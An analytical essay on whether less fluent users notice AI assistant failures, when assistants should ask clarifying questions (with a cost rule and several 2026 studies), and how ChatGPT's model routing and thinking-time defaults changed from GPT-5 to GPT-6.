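The link between fluency and noticing failures is partly a product of how users are labelled. When a user writes "that's wrong, the invoice was from May", the message counts as a sign of fluency and also makes the failure visible, while silently accepting the answer counts as a sign of non-fluency and leaves the failure hidden. This labelling would produce a strong link even if pushing back were purely a matter of temperament.

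The problem may affect the failure rates too. A user's correction is a strong hint that something went wrong, so the labelling models probably find failures more easily in the conversations of people who complain. In that case, the 24% failure rate for the least fluent users is too low.

Single-message conversations add to the difficulty because the user has no chance to refine the request or react to the answer. They made up 63% of the conversations in the earlier study. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell from 79% to 50%.

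A better test would rate people's skill in one set of conversations and count the failures they miss in another. Until someone runs that test, it is uncertain how much experts and non-experts differ in noticing failures. The warning against relying on complaints still holds, because it doesn't depend on why people stay silent.

#### Older models

These conversations used models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 mini, so the failure rates are for products well behind the current ones. To estimate how much has changed, Potts and Sudhof had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the old single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%.

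Most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user was there to react to the new answers. The experiment is good evidence that failures have become rarer, but it barely tests whether people now notice them. If the least fluent users' failures fell in the same proportion, their invisible failures would drop from 20 to about 5 per 100 conversations. This is a rough guess, because people may now bring harder requests than they did in 2023.

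### Thinking time as a measure of benefit

OpenAI reports that power users use seven times as much "thinking capabilities" as typical users. This figure counts reasoning tokens and doesn't measure whether users succeed. Power users use almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message, so the rest of the difference presumably comes from their sending more than twice as many messages. OpenAI's own employees use 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical subscriber.

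The ratio of the 95th percentile to the median is large for many activities that a few people do a lot. OpenAI counted only subscribers to the $20 plan, so everyone in the sample had the same models available. But the figure excludes users of the free version, where a designer would expect to find most non-expert users.

Reasoning tokens also depend heavily on the kind of task. In its June report, Anthropic counted all the tokens in work conversations, including the model's reasoning, and matched the conversations to occupations. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. Token use did tend to rise with wages across occupations, so the measure has some value. But a typical explanation used only a fifth as many tokens as the median conversation, and even a short explanation of why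 two medicines don't mix could be very useful to the person who gets it.

Skill can even reduce the count, since a clear request may need one attempt and a vague one four. When a router sets how long the model thinks, the count also partly reflects how the router works.

heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* makes a similar objection, that nobody can derive productivity from these figures, let alone a causal effect. It gives the example of OpenAI's finding that 19% of business users have never tried data analysis. Some of them may have no data to analyse. Token counts can help a team find out where people's use differs, but the team then has to look at the results.

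### Two studies with the same task for everyone

*Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2026) followed 36 students in a graduate course on data science for product managers, whose backgrounds ranged from music to computer science. They all did the same assignments in an online notebook with Google's Gemini model built in, and two teaching assistants graded the work using a fixed rubric.

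Students first did 15-minute tasks in class, some with AI and some without. Technically experienced students did significantly better than novices when working without AI, but there was no significant difference when both groups used it. Over the following weeks, the students did four longer assignments with AI and plenty of time, and those with more technical experience again did better. Each extra point on the experience scale was associated with a grade about 6 points higher (p = 0.041). Students' own ratings of their experience with language models didn't significantly predict their grades (p = 0.266).

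With only 36 students, the study can't establish that subject knowledge matters and prompting skill doesn't. The estimate for experience with language models is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8.5 grade points lower to 2.4 points higher for each extra point on the experience scale, so a small benefit remains possible. The gap seemed to disappear in the short tasks, but the study may have been too small to detect it.

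Rating yourself as experienced is also different from being good at prompting. The students' logs suggest that the technically experienced ones were in fact better at it. When they had the AI write code, 90% of those steps succeeded, compared with 79% for novices. (Claude labelled the logs, and one of the researchers found it right about 75% of the time.)

Prompting skill is hard to separate from subject knowledge. For example, Gemini often didn't have access to the column names in a student's data, so it made some up, and the code failed. Some novices repeatedly asked it to explain the error and write new code, while an experienced student gave it the correct name. The experienced student could write this better prompt because they understood the data.

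The second study, *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng, 2026), compared 85 people grouped by how they rated their own AI literacy and knowledge of home energy use. Each participant received the energy data of a real house in Austin, Texas, played the homeowner, and used GPT-4o, without a time limit, to find five changes in behaviour that would lower the bill. The researchers had worked out reference answers beforehand.

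No measure of interaction differed significantly between the groups. People with high AI literacy took about as many turns as the others and were no more likely to question a suggestion or mention a constraint. Their prompts were slightly longer, averaging 23 to 25 words compared with 19 to 20, but individuals varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

The groups differed significantly on only one of 20 measures. Participants with high AI literacy identified 76–77% of the five appliances in the reference answers, while those with low AI literacy identified 63–69%, a difference of about half an appliance per person. (One passage of the paper reverses the direction of this difference, but the group averages are clear.) With a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce an average of one false positive in 20 tests, so this result is at most weak evidence of a gap.

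Three conversations that Jung and colleagues describe in detail are more informative, because they show how little the amount of interaction reveals about the result:

| Participant | Turns | Average prompt | Match with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low AI literacy, low energy knowledge | 4 | 8.5 words | 80% |
| High AI literacy, low energy knowledge | 10 | 17 words | 20% |
| High AI literacy, high energy knowledge | 10 | 54.6 words | 100% |

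The second participant asked many follow-up questions, but all were about the model's first set of suggestions, which didn't fit the data. The third rejected a suggestion about the refrigerator, explained which temperatures were uncomfortable and proposed ceiling fans instead. A dashboard that counted turns would have given both conversations the same rating.

### How a team can measure its own gap

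A planned test avoids most of these problems. Take the tax helper and the question about deducting a laptop.

The team should first measure participants' prompting skill with a short exercise on another subject, such as planning a trip. It can count how many of the necessary facts each person gives the assistant, and check whether they notice an error the team has planted and get it corrected. It can measure subject knowledge separately with a few questions about tax. This takes more work than asking people how experienced they are, but it measures skill directly. Because the exercise comes before the main task and uses different material, it avoids the circularity in the WildChat study.

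Everyone then gets the same task. Each participant plays a self-employed designer in the United States who bought a laptop for $1,500 and uses it for work 60% of the time. The team should present these facts in a receipt, a work diary and a short video, because participants could paste a written summary straight into the chat. The team wants to know, among other things, whether participants realise that their employment status matters.

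Afterwards, participants write down the amount they would deduct. The right answer is the business share, $900. A tax adviser can mark the answers without seeing the conversations or knowing which participants are expert users. If the task has no single right answer, two people should mark some of the same work to see how well they agree, as the teaching assistants did in the data-science study. The marking shouldn't rely only on the assistant's own model.

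Before revealing the answer, the team asks participants whether they would file the return as it stands or check something first. This identifies people who had doubts but didn't type them, and who would seem to have noticed nothing if the team relied on the log alone. The team then classifies each attempt as right, wrong with the user suspecting a problem, or wrong without the user suspecting one.

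Suppose that, per 100 attempts, expert users get 12 wrong answers and suspect a problem in 8 of them, while non-experts get 25 and suspect a problem in 5. If people complain only when they suspect a problem, the team would get 8 complaints from experts and 5 from non-experts, and might conclude that the assistant works better for non-experts. But experts miss 4 errors and non-experts miss 20. The team should report unnoticed errors per 100 attempts rather than as a share of failures, because that share can fall simply when people notice more failures or when the total changes.

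Some participants should do the task with a web search instead of the assistant. If expert users do better there too, part of the gap isn't caused by prompting skill. The team can also have a tax adviser ask the assistant the question with all the relevant facts. If the answer is still wrong, the team needs a better model or better tax information, and changing how the assistant asks questions won't be enough.

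The number of participants needed depends on how small a gap the team wants to detect. If 70% of one group and 50% of the other get the answer right, about 90 people in each group give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the figures are 70% and 65%, a gap like the one in Anthropic's data, the team needs almost 1,400 in each group. Few teams can recruit that many people for every task, so they should start with tasks where an unnoticed error would have serious consequences and a large gap seems plausible.

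People may check answers more carefully in a test than they would at home because they know someone is watching. After launch, the team should therefore have a tax adviser review a random sample of real conversations, including those that ended with a thank-you, and group them by difficulty before comparing users. With users' permission, the team can also follow up on what happened to their returns, since the tax office may find an error months later that both the user and the adviser missed.

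## Responding to a request that leaves out something needed

Part of the gap between expert and non-expert users probably comes from what non-experts leave out. For example, someone who asks the tax helper about a laptop may not say whether they are self-employed. An expert user might mention this in the first message, or ask the assistant what else it needs to know. With other users, the assistant has to deal with the omission on its own.

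### Four ways to respond

An assistant can guess what the user meant and answer without comment. This is fine when a wrong guess does little harm and is easy to see. Somebody who asks for a pancake recipe and gets one for eight people will notice at once and can ask for a smaller one.

The assistant can also guess what is missing and state its assumption, as in "I've assumed Taylor is a colleague". This works best when one reading is much more likely than the others, because most users then only have to read one extra sentence. But the user has to be able to recognise a wrong assumption, and someone who has never heard of contact dermatitis can't judge "Assuming this is contact dermatitis".

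If a request has only two or three likely readings, the assistant can answer for each. For the laptop, two sentences are enough, one for self-employed people and one for employees. Users get an answer immediately and know which case applies to them. This stops working as the number of missing facts grows, since three yes-or-no facts already make eight cases.

The remaining option is to ask a clarifying question before answering. This is best when the answer would be long, when the request has many possible readings, or when acting on the wrong one would have serious consequences. A tax helper has to ask about employment before it fills in a return, because only one figure can go on the form. The user also has to be able to answer the question. A patient can say whether a rash is spreading, but asking which kind of eczema it is leaves them to make the diagnosis they need help with.

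An assistant can give useful information before asking for what is missing. If someone asks about a rash, it could first list the warning signs that call for urgent care, then ask about new medicines. That way, someone who closes the app without replying has still seen the warning signs.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the likeliest reading of a request is right 70% of the time. An assistant that always answers on that reading goes wrong in the other 30% of cases, so a clarifying question can raise its success rate by at most 30 points. Asking is worthwhile if this gain is worth more than the delay and effort. Let p be the chance that the likeliest reading is right, L the loss from answering on a wrong one, and c the cost of the question. The assistant should ask when

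(1 − p) × L > c

This is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. A fact is worth seeking only if it could change what you do.

If a question takes 20 seconds to read and answer, and the user's time is worth $20 an hour, c is about 11 cents. The team should compare this with the average loss that a question could prevent, shown in the table.

| Chance that the likeliest reading is right | Wrong reading costs a minute (33 cents) | Wrong reading costs 15 minutes ($5) | Wrong reading costs $200 |
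|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 cents | $2.50 | $100 |
| 70% | 10 cents | $1.50 | $60 |
| 95% | 2 cents | 25 cents | $10 |
| 99% | 0.3 cents | 5 cents | $2 |

At 70%, asking about a request that takes a minute to redo is roughly break-even. For a $200 mistake, this version of the rule favours asking until the assistant is more than 99.9% sure, which would make for a very tiresome assistant. (Including how people behave after a question lowers that figure a lot.)

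Stating an assumption is often better than either option in the table, asking or guessing silently. Suppose the statement takes three seconds to read, four in five users notice when the assumption is wrong, and correcting it takes them a minute. If a wrong guess costs $5 and the assistant is 95% sure, a silent guess loses 25 cents on average, a question costs 11 cents and a stated assumption costs about 8. At 70%, the stated assumption costs about 40 cents, so asking is better. At moderate stakes, then, it is best for the assistant to state its assumption when it is fairly sure and ask when it isn't.

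A team can estimate p by collecting a hundred real requests of one kind and asking the people who sent them what they meant. If 70 of the 100 people who asked about a laptop were self-employed, p is 70%. The model's own confidence is easier to get, but the team needs to check it against answers from real users.

### Models notice ambiguity but rarely ask about it

To follow any such rule, a model has to recognise that a request has more than one reading and then act on that. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested these two abilities separately on ten models, using 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.

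When the researchers asked models whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged roughly 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When the researchers simply asked them the same questions, over 95% of responses typically contained an answer. Claude models asked clarifying questions most often, but only for about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them more accurate but even less likely to ask for clarification. That is a problem for assistants that search the web before replying, because a page about one film of *Annie* can't show which film the user had in mind. Compared with people, the models attributed ambiguity to shared names too often and to scope too rarely, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent or a single battle.

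Having the model ask whenever it judges a request ambiguous would produce a lot of pointless questions, because most of the models also flagged many clear questions as ambiguous. The ask-or-answer rule depends on how likely each reading is and how serious a mistake would be, and a yes-or-no judgement of ambiguity doesn't provide that information.

The 5% figure is out of date because the newest models in the test were from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation. Current assistants ask more often, and Anthropic already relies on Claude to ask about a user's audience when it matters. The test prompt also included a request for an answer, which may have discouraged questions. Trivia questions have little in common with a request for a rash cream, where the missing fact is about the user. The study's more lasting result is that a model may be able to detect a gap in a request and still answer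 as if there were none, so a team has to test what its assistant does with real requests.

### Training models to ask

Su and Cardie blame the way companies train models. In a common method, people rate a model's responses, and training makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely. If raters prefer confident answers over clarifying questions, the model learns not to express doubt. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

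Raters are more likely to undervalue a clarifying question if they judge one reply at a time. "Are you self-employed or an employee?" looks like a poor reply next to a full explanation of a tax deduction. Its value only appears two messages later, when a self-employed user gets the right figure or an employee learns not to claim. Newer methods therefore score a reply by how the conversation turns out, or train the model on pairs of replies, one containing a clarifying question and the other an answer based on a guess.

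Teaching a model to ask questions seems fairly easy. The simplest method is to fine-tune it (train it further) on example conversations in which the right next step is sometimes a question. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, did this with two small models, using conversations about financial tables. Before the training, the models almost never asked when they should have. Afterwards, they made the right choice on 68% and 71% of ambiguous requests, and were only one or two points worse at answering clear requests directly.

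Getting the right answer afterwards was much harder. When the models correctly chose to ask, they then answered correctly only 28% and 18% of the time. Across all ambiguous requests, including those where they should have asked and didn't, they were right 19% and 13% of the time.

Su and Healey conclude that the main weakness is answering after the clarification, but some of the failures they counted come from bad questions. A model that asked about the wrong thing still got credit for choosing to ask, and the simulated user (GPT-4o) replied only that the question was irrelevant. The models were also far smaller, at 7 and 8 billion parameters, than those behind the main commercial assistants, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The distinction between asking and answering correctly still matters, because a team that counts how often its assistant asks, or even how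 often it asks at the right moment, may see a big improvement while users get hardly any more correct answers.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

Both companies publish documents describing how their models should interpret a request. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent the first of five values. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) says this means the model should work out what the user wants, even when the literal wording suggests something else. OpenAI's post announcing the change, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that more capable models will encounter situations their instructions don't cover.

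OpenAI also limits how far a model should go in inferring what a user wants. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", since this would replace the user's judgement with the model's. If someone asks for help sending an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't act as if they had already decided not to send it.

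The advice for unclear requests is close to the four options above. According to Mowshowitz, the model should cover several readings if it can and ask for clarification as needed. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if the payee's bank details have changed.

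Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't help with difficult cases. The bank details example fits this complaint, since almost everybody would want to be asked. A familiar bill that has gone up by $15 is a harder case. If 1 in 20 such increases is a mistake the user would want to dispute, asking saves 75 cents on average. That easily justifies a 20-second question to someone sitting at the screen, but perhaps not a message that interrupts dinner.

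Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to pay attention to underlying goals and unstated standards. For example, a user who asks for a shorter cover letter presumably still wants it to mention the job.

The documents differ more in form than in their advice on this point. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as an account of good character. In theory, rules should make it easier to predict when a model will ask, and a description of character should carry over better to requests that nobody foresaw. Nobody seems to have tested whether the difference in form changes how models handle underspecified requests. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that the constitution directly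 shapes Claude's behaviour through training, but that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

OpenAI's revision also covers using information the model already has about the user instead of asking. If someone told the assistant in March that they were self-employed, the assistant can be much more confident in the most likely reading of the laptop question without asking. But they may have taken a job since. KIberblick reports that OpenAI wants its models to weigh the risk that information is out of date, to distinguish what users said from what the model inferred, and never to let an inferred preference override an explicit instruction. For the laptop, a good compromise is to say "You said in March that you were self-employed, so I've used that", so that the user can correct the assumption.

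### When a long-running agent should ask

A wrong guess can do more damage when an agent works for an hour without supervision. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It is also harder for an agent to know when to ask, because some gaps only appear once the work has started.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly the answer to a clarifying question loses its value. In their model, if C is the share of the agent's steps so far that depended on the missing fact, and the agent can't undo those steps, the answer keeps at most 1 − C of its original value. Suppose an agent has been building a report for calendar quarters, but the user meant fiscal quarters. If 60% of its steps so far depended on that choice, the answer is worth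 at most 40% of what it was worth at the start.

To test this, the researchers removed one piece of information from each of 84 tasks and then supplied it at a set point in the agent's work. The agents couldn't ask for it, so the results measure the value of the information separately from their ability to ask. The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded, for three groups of tasks.

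| When the missing information arrived | Tool use, goal missing | Tool use, data source missing | Code repair, goal missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

On the tool-use tasks, an assistant that learned the goal 10% of the way through did almost as well as one that knew it from the start, but by 30% most of the benefit was gone. Delay mattered much less in code repair, where a late answer was still far better than none, probably because the assistant could rewrite a function.

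The paper's abstract states that agents do worse when they ask for clarification after the midpoint than when they never ask. The results show this only in some cases, such as the last rows for a missing data source. Each column is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask questions during simulated office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude completed more tasks than GPT-5.2 (11% compared with 3%) despite asking in fewer sessions, though the two models differ in many other ways. Newer models have since replaced all three.

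An agent should confirm the goal before starting and ask about data sources and formats in the first half of the job. It should also ask before any step it can't undo, however late. The user may walk away after sending the request, so the agent should put its early questions in a single message while the user is still at the screen.

### What happens after people answer a question

So far, this section has treated a question as a way to get information, though one that causes some delay. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked at whether a question also affects how carefully people read the answer that follows.

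#### The design

The researchers recruited 180 people online and gave each person three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as planning a trip to New York or finding an apartment in Chicago. Each decision had three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement and an open preference. For example, one part required a smart lock to be installed within a week but left open whether the participant would install it themselves or have someone else do it.

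All participants sent the assistant the same prewritten request. The assistant answered half of them immediately and first asked the other half about their preferences on two of the three parts. The answers followed those preferences, and used a randomly picked preference for any part the assistant hadn't asked about. Language models had generated all the paragraphs in advance and two researchers had checked them, so both groups read answers of about the same length and style.

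Each participant got one correct answer and two with a planted error. The errors always broke a fixed requirement and never contradicted a stated preference. For example, someone who had chosen to install the lock themselves got one they could install, but it took two weeks to arrive. In the group that answered questions, one error was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other was in the part it hadn't. Participants could find each error by comparing the answer with the list of requirements on the screen, without any outside knowledge. They then either accepted the answer unchanged or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and explained why.

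#### The results

| Measure | Without questions | With questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | 0.003 |
| Time spent on the decision page | 81 seconds | 60 seconds | 0.024 |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | 0.039 |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | 0.034 |
| Wrong answers where the participant named the error | 38% | 30% | 0.14 |
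| Wrong answers where they later said they had noticed it | 50% | 40% | 0.075 |
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me" (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 0.020 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | 0.043 |
| Felt need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | 0.009 |

People who had answered questions were happier with the assistant, spent about a third less time reading its answers and accepted more of them, whether or not the answers were correct. The effects were small to moderate (d = 0.54 for reading time and 0.38 for acceptance overall). Ratings of trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly, so a survey about trust would not have detected the change in behaviour.

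The questions raised acceptance by 15 points for correct answers and 13 points for wrong ones. People accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones by 22 points without questions and 24 points with them. So the questions made people more accepting without making them noticeably better or worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

Participants who answered the assistant's questions accepted 60% of the answers with an error in a part it had asked about, compared with 43% when the error was in the other part. They named the error in 23% and 37% of cases, respectively. The group that was asked no questions accepted 39%, so nearly all of the extra acceptance concerned the parts that the questions had covered. People who had said how they wanted the lock installed seem to have treated installation as settled.

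The 13-point rise in accepted errors probably overstates the harm. In the group without questions, every part of the answer followed a preference picked at random, which gave people more reasons to ask for changes unrelated to the error. Requests about preferences were more common in that group (19% of answers compared with 11%). Naming the error, a stricter measure, fell by 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Zheng and colleagues suggest two explanations that their data can't separate: the exchange made people feel understood, or an answer that visibly matched their choice seemed to need less checking. Shorter reading times could also mean that people had already thought about the options while answering the questions.

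The participants weren't buying a real lock with their own money, and might have read more carefully if they had been. On the other hand, most were regular users of AI, and 143 of the 180 said they always or often check details themselves. People who check less may do worse. Since everyone sent the same request, the experiment can't show whether prompting skill makes a difference.

Participants still left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of the cases where they said afterwards that they had noticed the problem.

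### A revised rule

The first version of the rule assumed that a question always leads to the right reading and has no effect on the user except delay. A more realistic version is to ask when

(q − p) × L > c + e × m × M

Here q is the chance that the assistant has the right reading after asking, which is below 100% because it can ask about the wrong thing or misuse the reply. The last term is the new loss, where e is the probability that the answer contains some other error, m is the extra share of such errors that users accept because of the question, and M is the loss from each one they accept. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that m is about 0.13, or 0.08 if the team counts only errors that users name.

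In the laptop example, the tax helper should still ask. Suppose that asking raises the chance of reading the request correctly from 70% to 95%, one answer in ten contains some other error, and either kind of mistake costs $200. Asking then saves an average of $50 and costs $2.71, almost all of it from reduced checking.

The revision matters more when the assistant is already nearly sure. If it has the right reading 97% of the time and a question would raise this to 98%, asking gains $2 but still costs $2.71, so the assistant should state its assumption instead. When both kinds of mistake cost the same and the delay is negligible, the rule reduces to asking only if q − p is greater than e × m, which is 1.3 percentage points here. The revised rule therefore prevents tiresome questioning that continues until the assistant is 99.9% sure.

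The rule is also a reason not to ask about small things when bigger things could go wrong. Suppose someone is buying earbuds and the assistant asks which of two colours they prefer. The wrong colour would cause a dollar's worth of annoyance. Asking raises the chance of getting the right one from 50% to 95%, which is worth 45 cents. But the user also needs to be able to return the earbuds, and one answer in ten recommends a pair they can't return, at a cost of $50. If the question makes users miss another 13% of those errors, it costs 65 cents in missed errors and 11 cents in time. It would then do more harm than good, even though users would probably say they liked it.

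These numbers are only illustrations, and m comes from one experiment with made-up purchases. In that experiment, most of the extra acceptance was in the parts the assistant had asked about, so a question about colour might not affect how people check the returns policy. A team should measure m for its own product by planting errors in test answers, with and without asking a question first.

### Keeping people alert after a question

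A team can reduce the new cost by making errors rarer or easier to see. The most direct way to make them easier to see is to restate the user's fixed requirements beside the answer. In the experiment, though, the requirements were already on the screen next to the answer, and people still accepted half of the wrong answers after answering questions. A separate list leaves the user to find the matching sentence and do the comparison. A better display would do it for them, one requirement at a time:

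| You need | This suggestion |
|---|---|
| Installed within 7 days | Lock arrives in 14 days |
| Keypad entry | Yes |

Someone who would skim past "ships in two weeks" in a paragraph has a good chance of seeing the problem in a list of requirements. The list also gives users a chance to notice that a requirement is missing, which matters most for people who didn't know what to mention.

The assistant should fill in the right-hand column from the seller's page or another source, and ordinary software can compare dates and prices. If the model only reviews its own paragraph, it may repeat the mistake and mark it as correct. Zheng and colleagues also suggest extra automatic checks on the parts of an answer that follow from a clarifying question, because users examine those parts least. The assistant can identify these parts, so the checks would be fairly easy to build. In the earbuds example,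 a check that cut the rate of unreturnable recommendations from one in 10 to one in 50 would reduce the total cost of the question to 24 cents, making it worthwhile again to ask about colour.

The assistant's wording can also help separate what the user's reply settled from what is still open, as in "You chose to install it yourself, so I looked for locks that don't need a locksmith. I haven't confirmed the delivery date." Zheng and colleagues warn against just marking a topic as covered, because this could strengthen the impression that nobody needs to look at it again.

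When a decision is expensive or hard to reverse, the assistant can ask a second question after the answer, such as "The lock arrives on the 14th. When do you need it working?" The user has to think about the deadline to answer this, whereas they can easily say yes to "Does this look right?" without checking. Because the question takes effort to answer, the assistant should ask it just before a purchase or a filing, not after every suggestion.

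The experiment didn't test any of these remedies, and some may fail. A table of ticks might make people accept answers even more readily. A team can test a remedy by repeating the comparison with a third group that gets both the clarifying questions and the remedy. If the remedy works, that group should accept fewer wrong answers and about as many correct ones.

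## Choosing the model and its thinking time for the user

Even after an assistant has interpreted a request correctly, the quality of its answer depends on two settings that most people never change. These are which model writes the answer and how long it thinks first, measured in the reasoning tokens it produces before replying. People who know about these settings can choose a more capable model and more thinking time for harder questions.

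Longer thinking often makes answers more accurate. In June 2025 OpenAI released o3-pro, which used the same underlying model as o3 but thought for longer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), expert reviewers preferred o3-pro in every category they tested. It also did better on academic tests that counted a question as solved only if the model answered correctly in all four attempts. But it used more computing and could take minutes to answer, which is unnecessary for a simple request such as a pancake recipe. OpenAI recommended it for hard questions where reliability matters more than speed.

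Thinking can't supply a missing fact, so an assistant should ask any clarifying question before it starts thinking at length. Otherwise the user may wait a minute and then be asked a question, such as "Are you self-employed?", that the assistant could have asked immediately.

### ChatGPT's defaults from GPT-5 to GPT-6

In mid-2025, a ChatGPT subscriber could choose between GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, among others. A newcomer couldn't tell from the names that o3 was a reasoning model and GPT-4o wasn't. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, even Sam Altman said that OpenAI hated the menu as much as its users did.

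On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router, software that chooses the model or thinking time for each request. Paying users could still select the thinking version themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports figures from OpenAI CEO Sam Altman from shortly after the launch. Use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20 Plus plan.

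The earlier Plus figure is good evidence that few people change a default. Those subscribers were paying for reasoning models and could select them from a menu, but hardly used them until the router chose for them. The router may not have caused the whole increase, since the launch also brought publicity and a large allowance of thinking messages. The figures also measure only use, so they don't show how many answers improved.

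OpenAI removed the older models at the same time, and many frequent users were furious. They complained of a "lobotomized" chatbot with much less personality, according to Gizmodo. Within five days OpenAI had put GPT-4o back in the menu for paying users and added a choice between Auto, Fast and Thinking. Three days later it made GPT-5's default personality warmer. Much of the anger was about how the chatbot talked, and routing questions by difficulty doesn't address a preference for GPT-4o's manner. A team should find out what people use a menu for before replacing it.

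OpenAI then heard from users that thinking took too long. In September 2025 it let paying users set the thinking time and lowered the default for Plus from "Extended" to "Standard". It shortened Standard in January 2026, after observing that users preferred faster responses, and again in February. The January change also shortened Extended by mistake, so subscribers who had chosen more thinking got less of it under the same label until OpenAI restored it 25 days later.

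Free users and subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan than Plus, lost the router on 11 December 2025, four months after its launch. After that, they got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking from a tools menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching.

In June 2026 OpenAI simplified the model picker for Plus and Pro. The main options became Instant, Medium and High, with Extra High and two further settings for Pro subscribers. Users could also choose whether Instant should switch to Medium automatically. These names are clearer than "o3" because they describe an amount of thinking, but users still have to work out which questions need more of it.

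In August 2026 free users got a "Think" button for harder questions, which is easier to find than an item in a tools menu. In OpenAI's screenshot, the button appears with a box titled "Get smarter answers" that offers both deeper reasoning and an upgrade to Plus. Plus and Pro users got a slider. The Decoder doubted that the slider would help, because users had largely ignored the earlier model switcher and choosing a model had probably mattered more than choosing among five levels of reasoning. However, Plus and Pro users now got both quick and slow answers from the same model, an improvement that dealt with part of what had upset people a year earlier. OpenAI wanted more thinking to feel like extra time instead of a change of personality.

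On 14 September OpenAI also retired automatic switching for Plus and Pro, except for safety purposes. The router had lasted 13 months on those plans. OpenAI released GPT-6 to paying users on 7 October and planned to start giving it to free users the next day. GPT-6 can start answering while it is still thinking and then add to the answer, which makes long waits much less tedious.

### What a free user gets now

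At the end of October 2026, free users who didn't change any settings got a model called Luna at the Instant level. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the free plan didn't include the Medium and High levels, and pressing Think made Luna reason more but didn't switch the user to a stronger model. Text chats were unlimited, apart from safeguards against abuse.

OpenAI's pages differ on which version of Luna free users get. The release notes list GPT-6 Luna, and *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* (Kanchwala, 2026) also reports that free users get the new version. The help page still lists GPT-5.6 Luna. The rollout may have been incomplete, or one page may have been out of date. With either version, a free user gets long thinking only by asking for it.

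Some automatic selection remains, including a form of routing for speed. Since April 2026, ChatGPT has been able to answer common factual questions, such as which team has won the most Super Bowls, with a faster, ready-made reply. These "Fast answers" don't use the user's past chats, and people can turn them off in the settings.

The free default has also become more accurate. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 62% less common with the new default, GPT-5.6 Luna, than with the previous one, GPT-5.5 Instant. They were 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger model for subscribers. If the old model made an error in 20 answers out of 100, Luna would make one in about 8 and Sol in about 6. On this test, free users gained far more from the switch to Luna than they would from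 a further move to Sol.

This is OpenAI's internal test, and it counts a wrong date the same as a wrong dose. It also measures errors, so it may not penalize an accurate answer that leaves out a warning sign. Still, it suggests that routing matters less as the fast model improves, because fewer questions are too hard for that model.

### Why OpenAI withdrew the router

In its December 2025 release note, OpenAI gave "To maximize choice" as its reason for withdrawing the router. That is hard to accept, because free users could already select Thinking by hand while the router was running. Withdrawing it changed what happened to people who chose nothing. To give free users more choice, OpenAI could have added a switch to turn the router off, similar to the Fast option that paying users already had.

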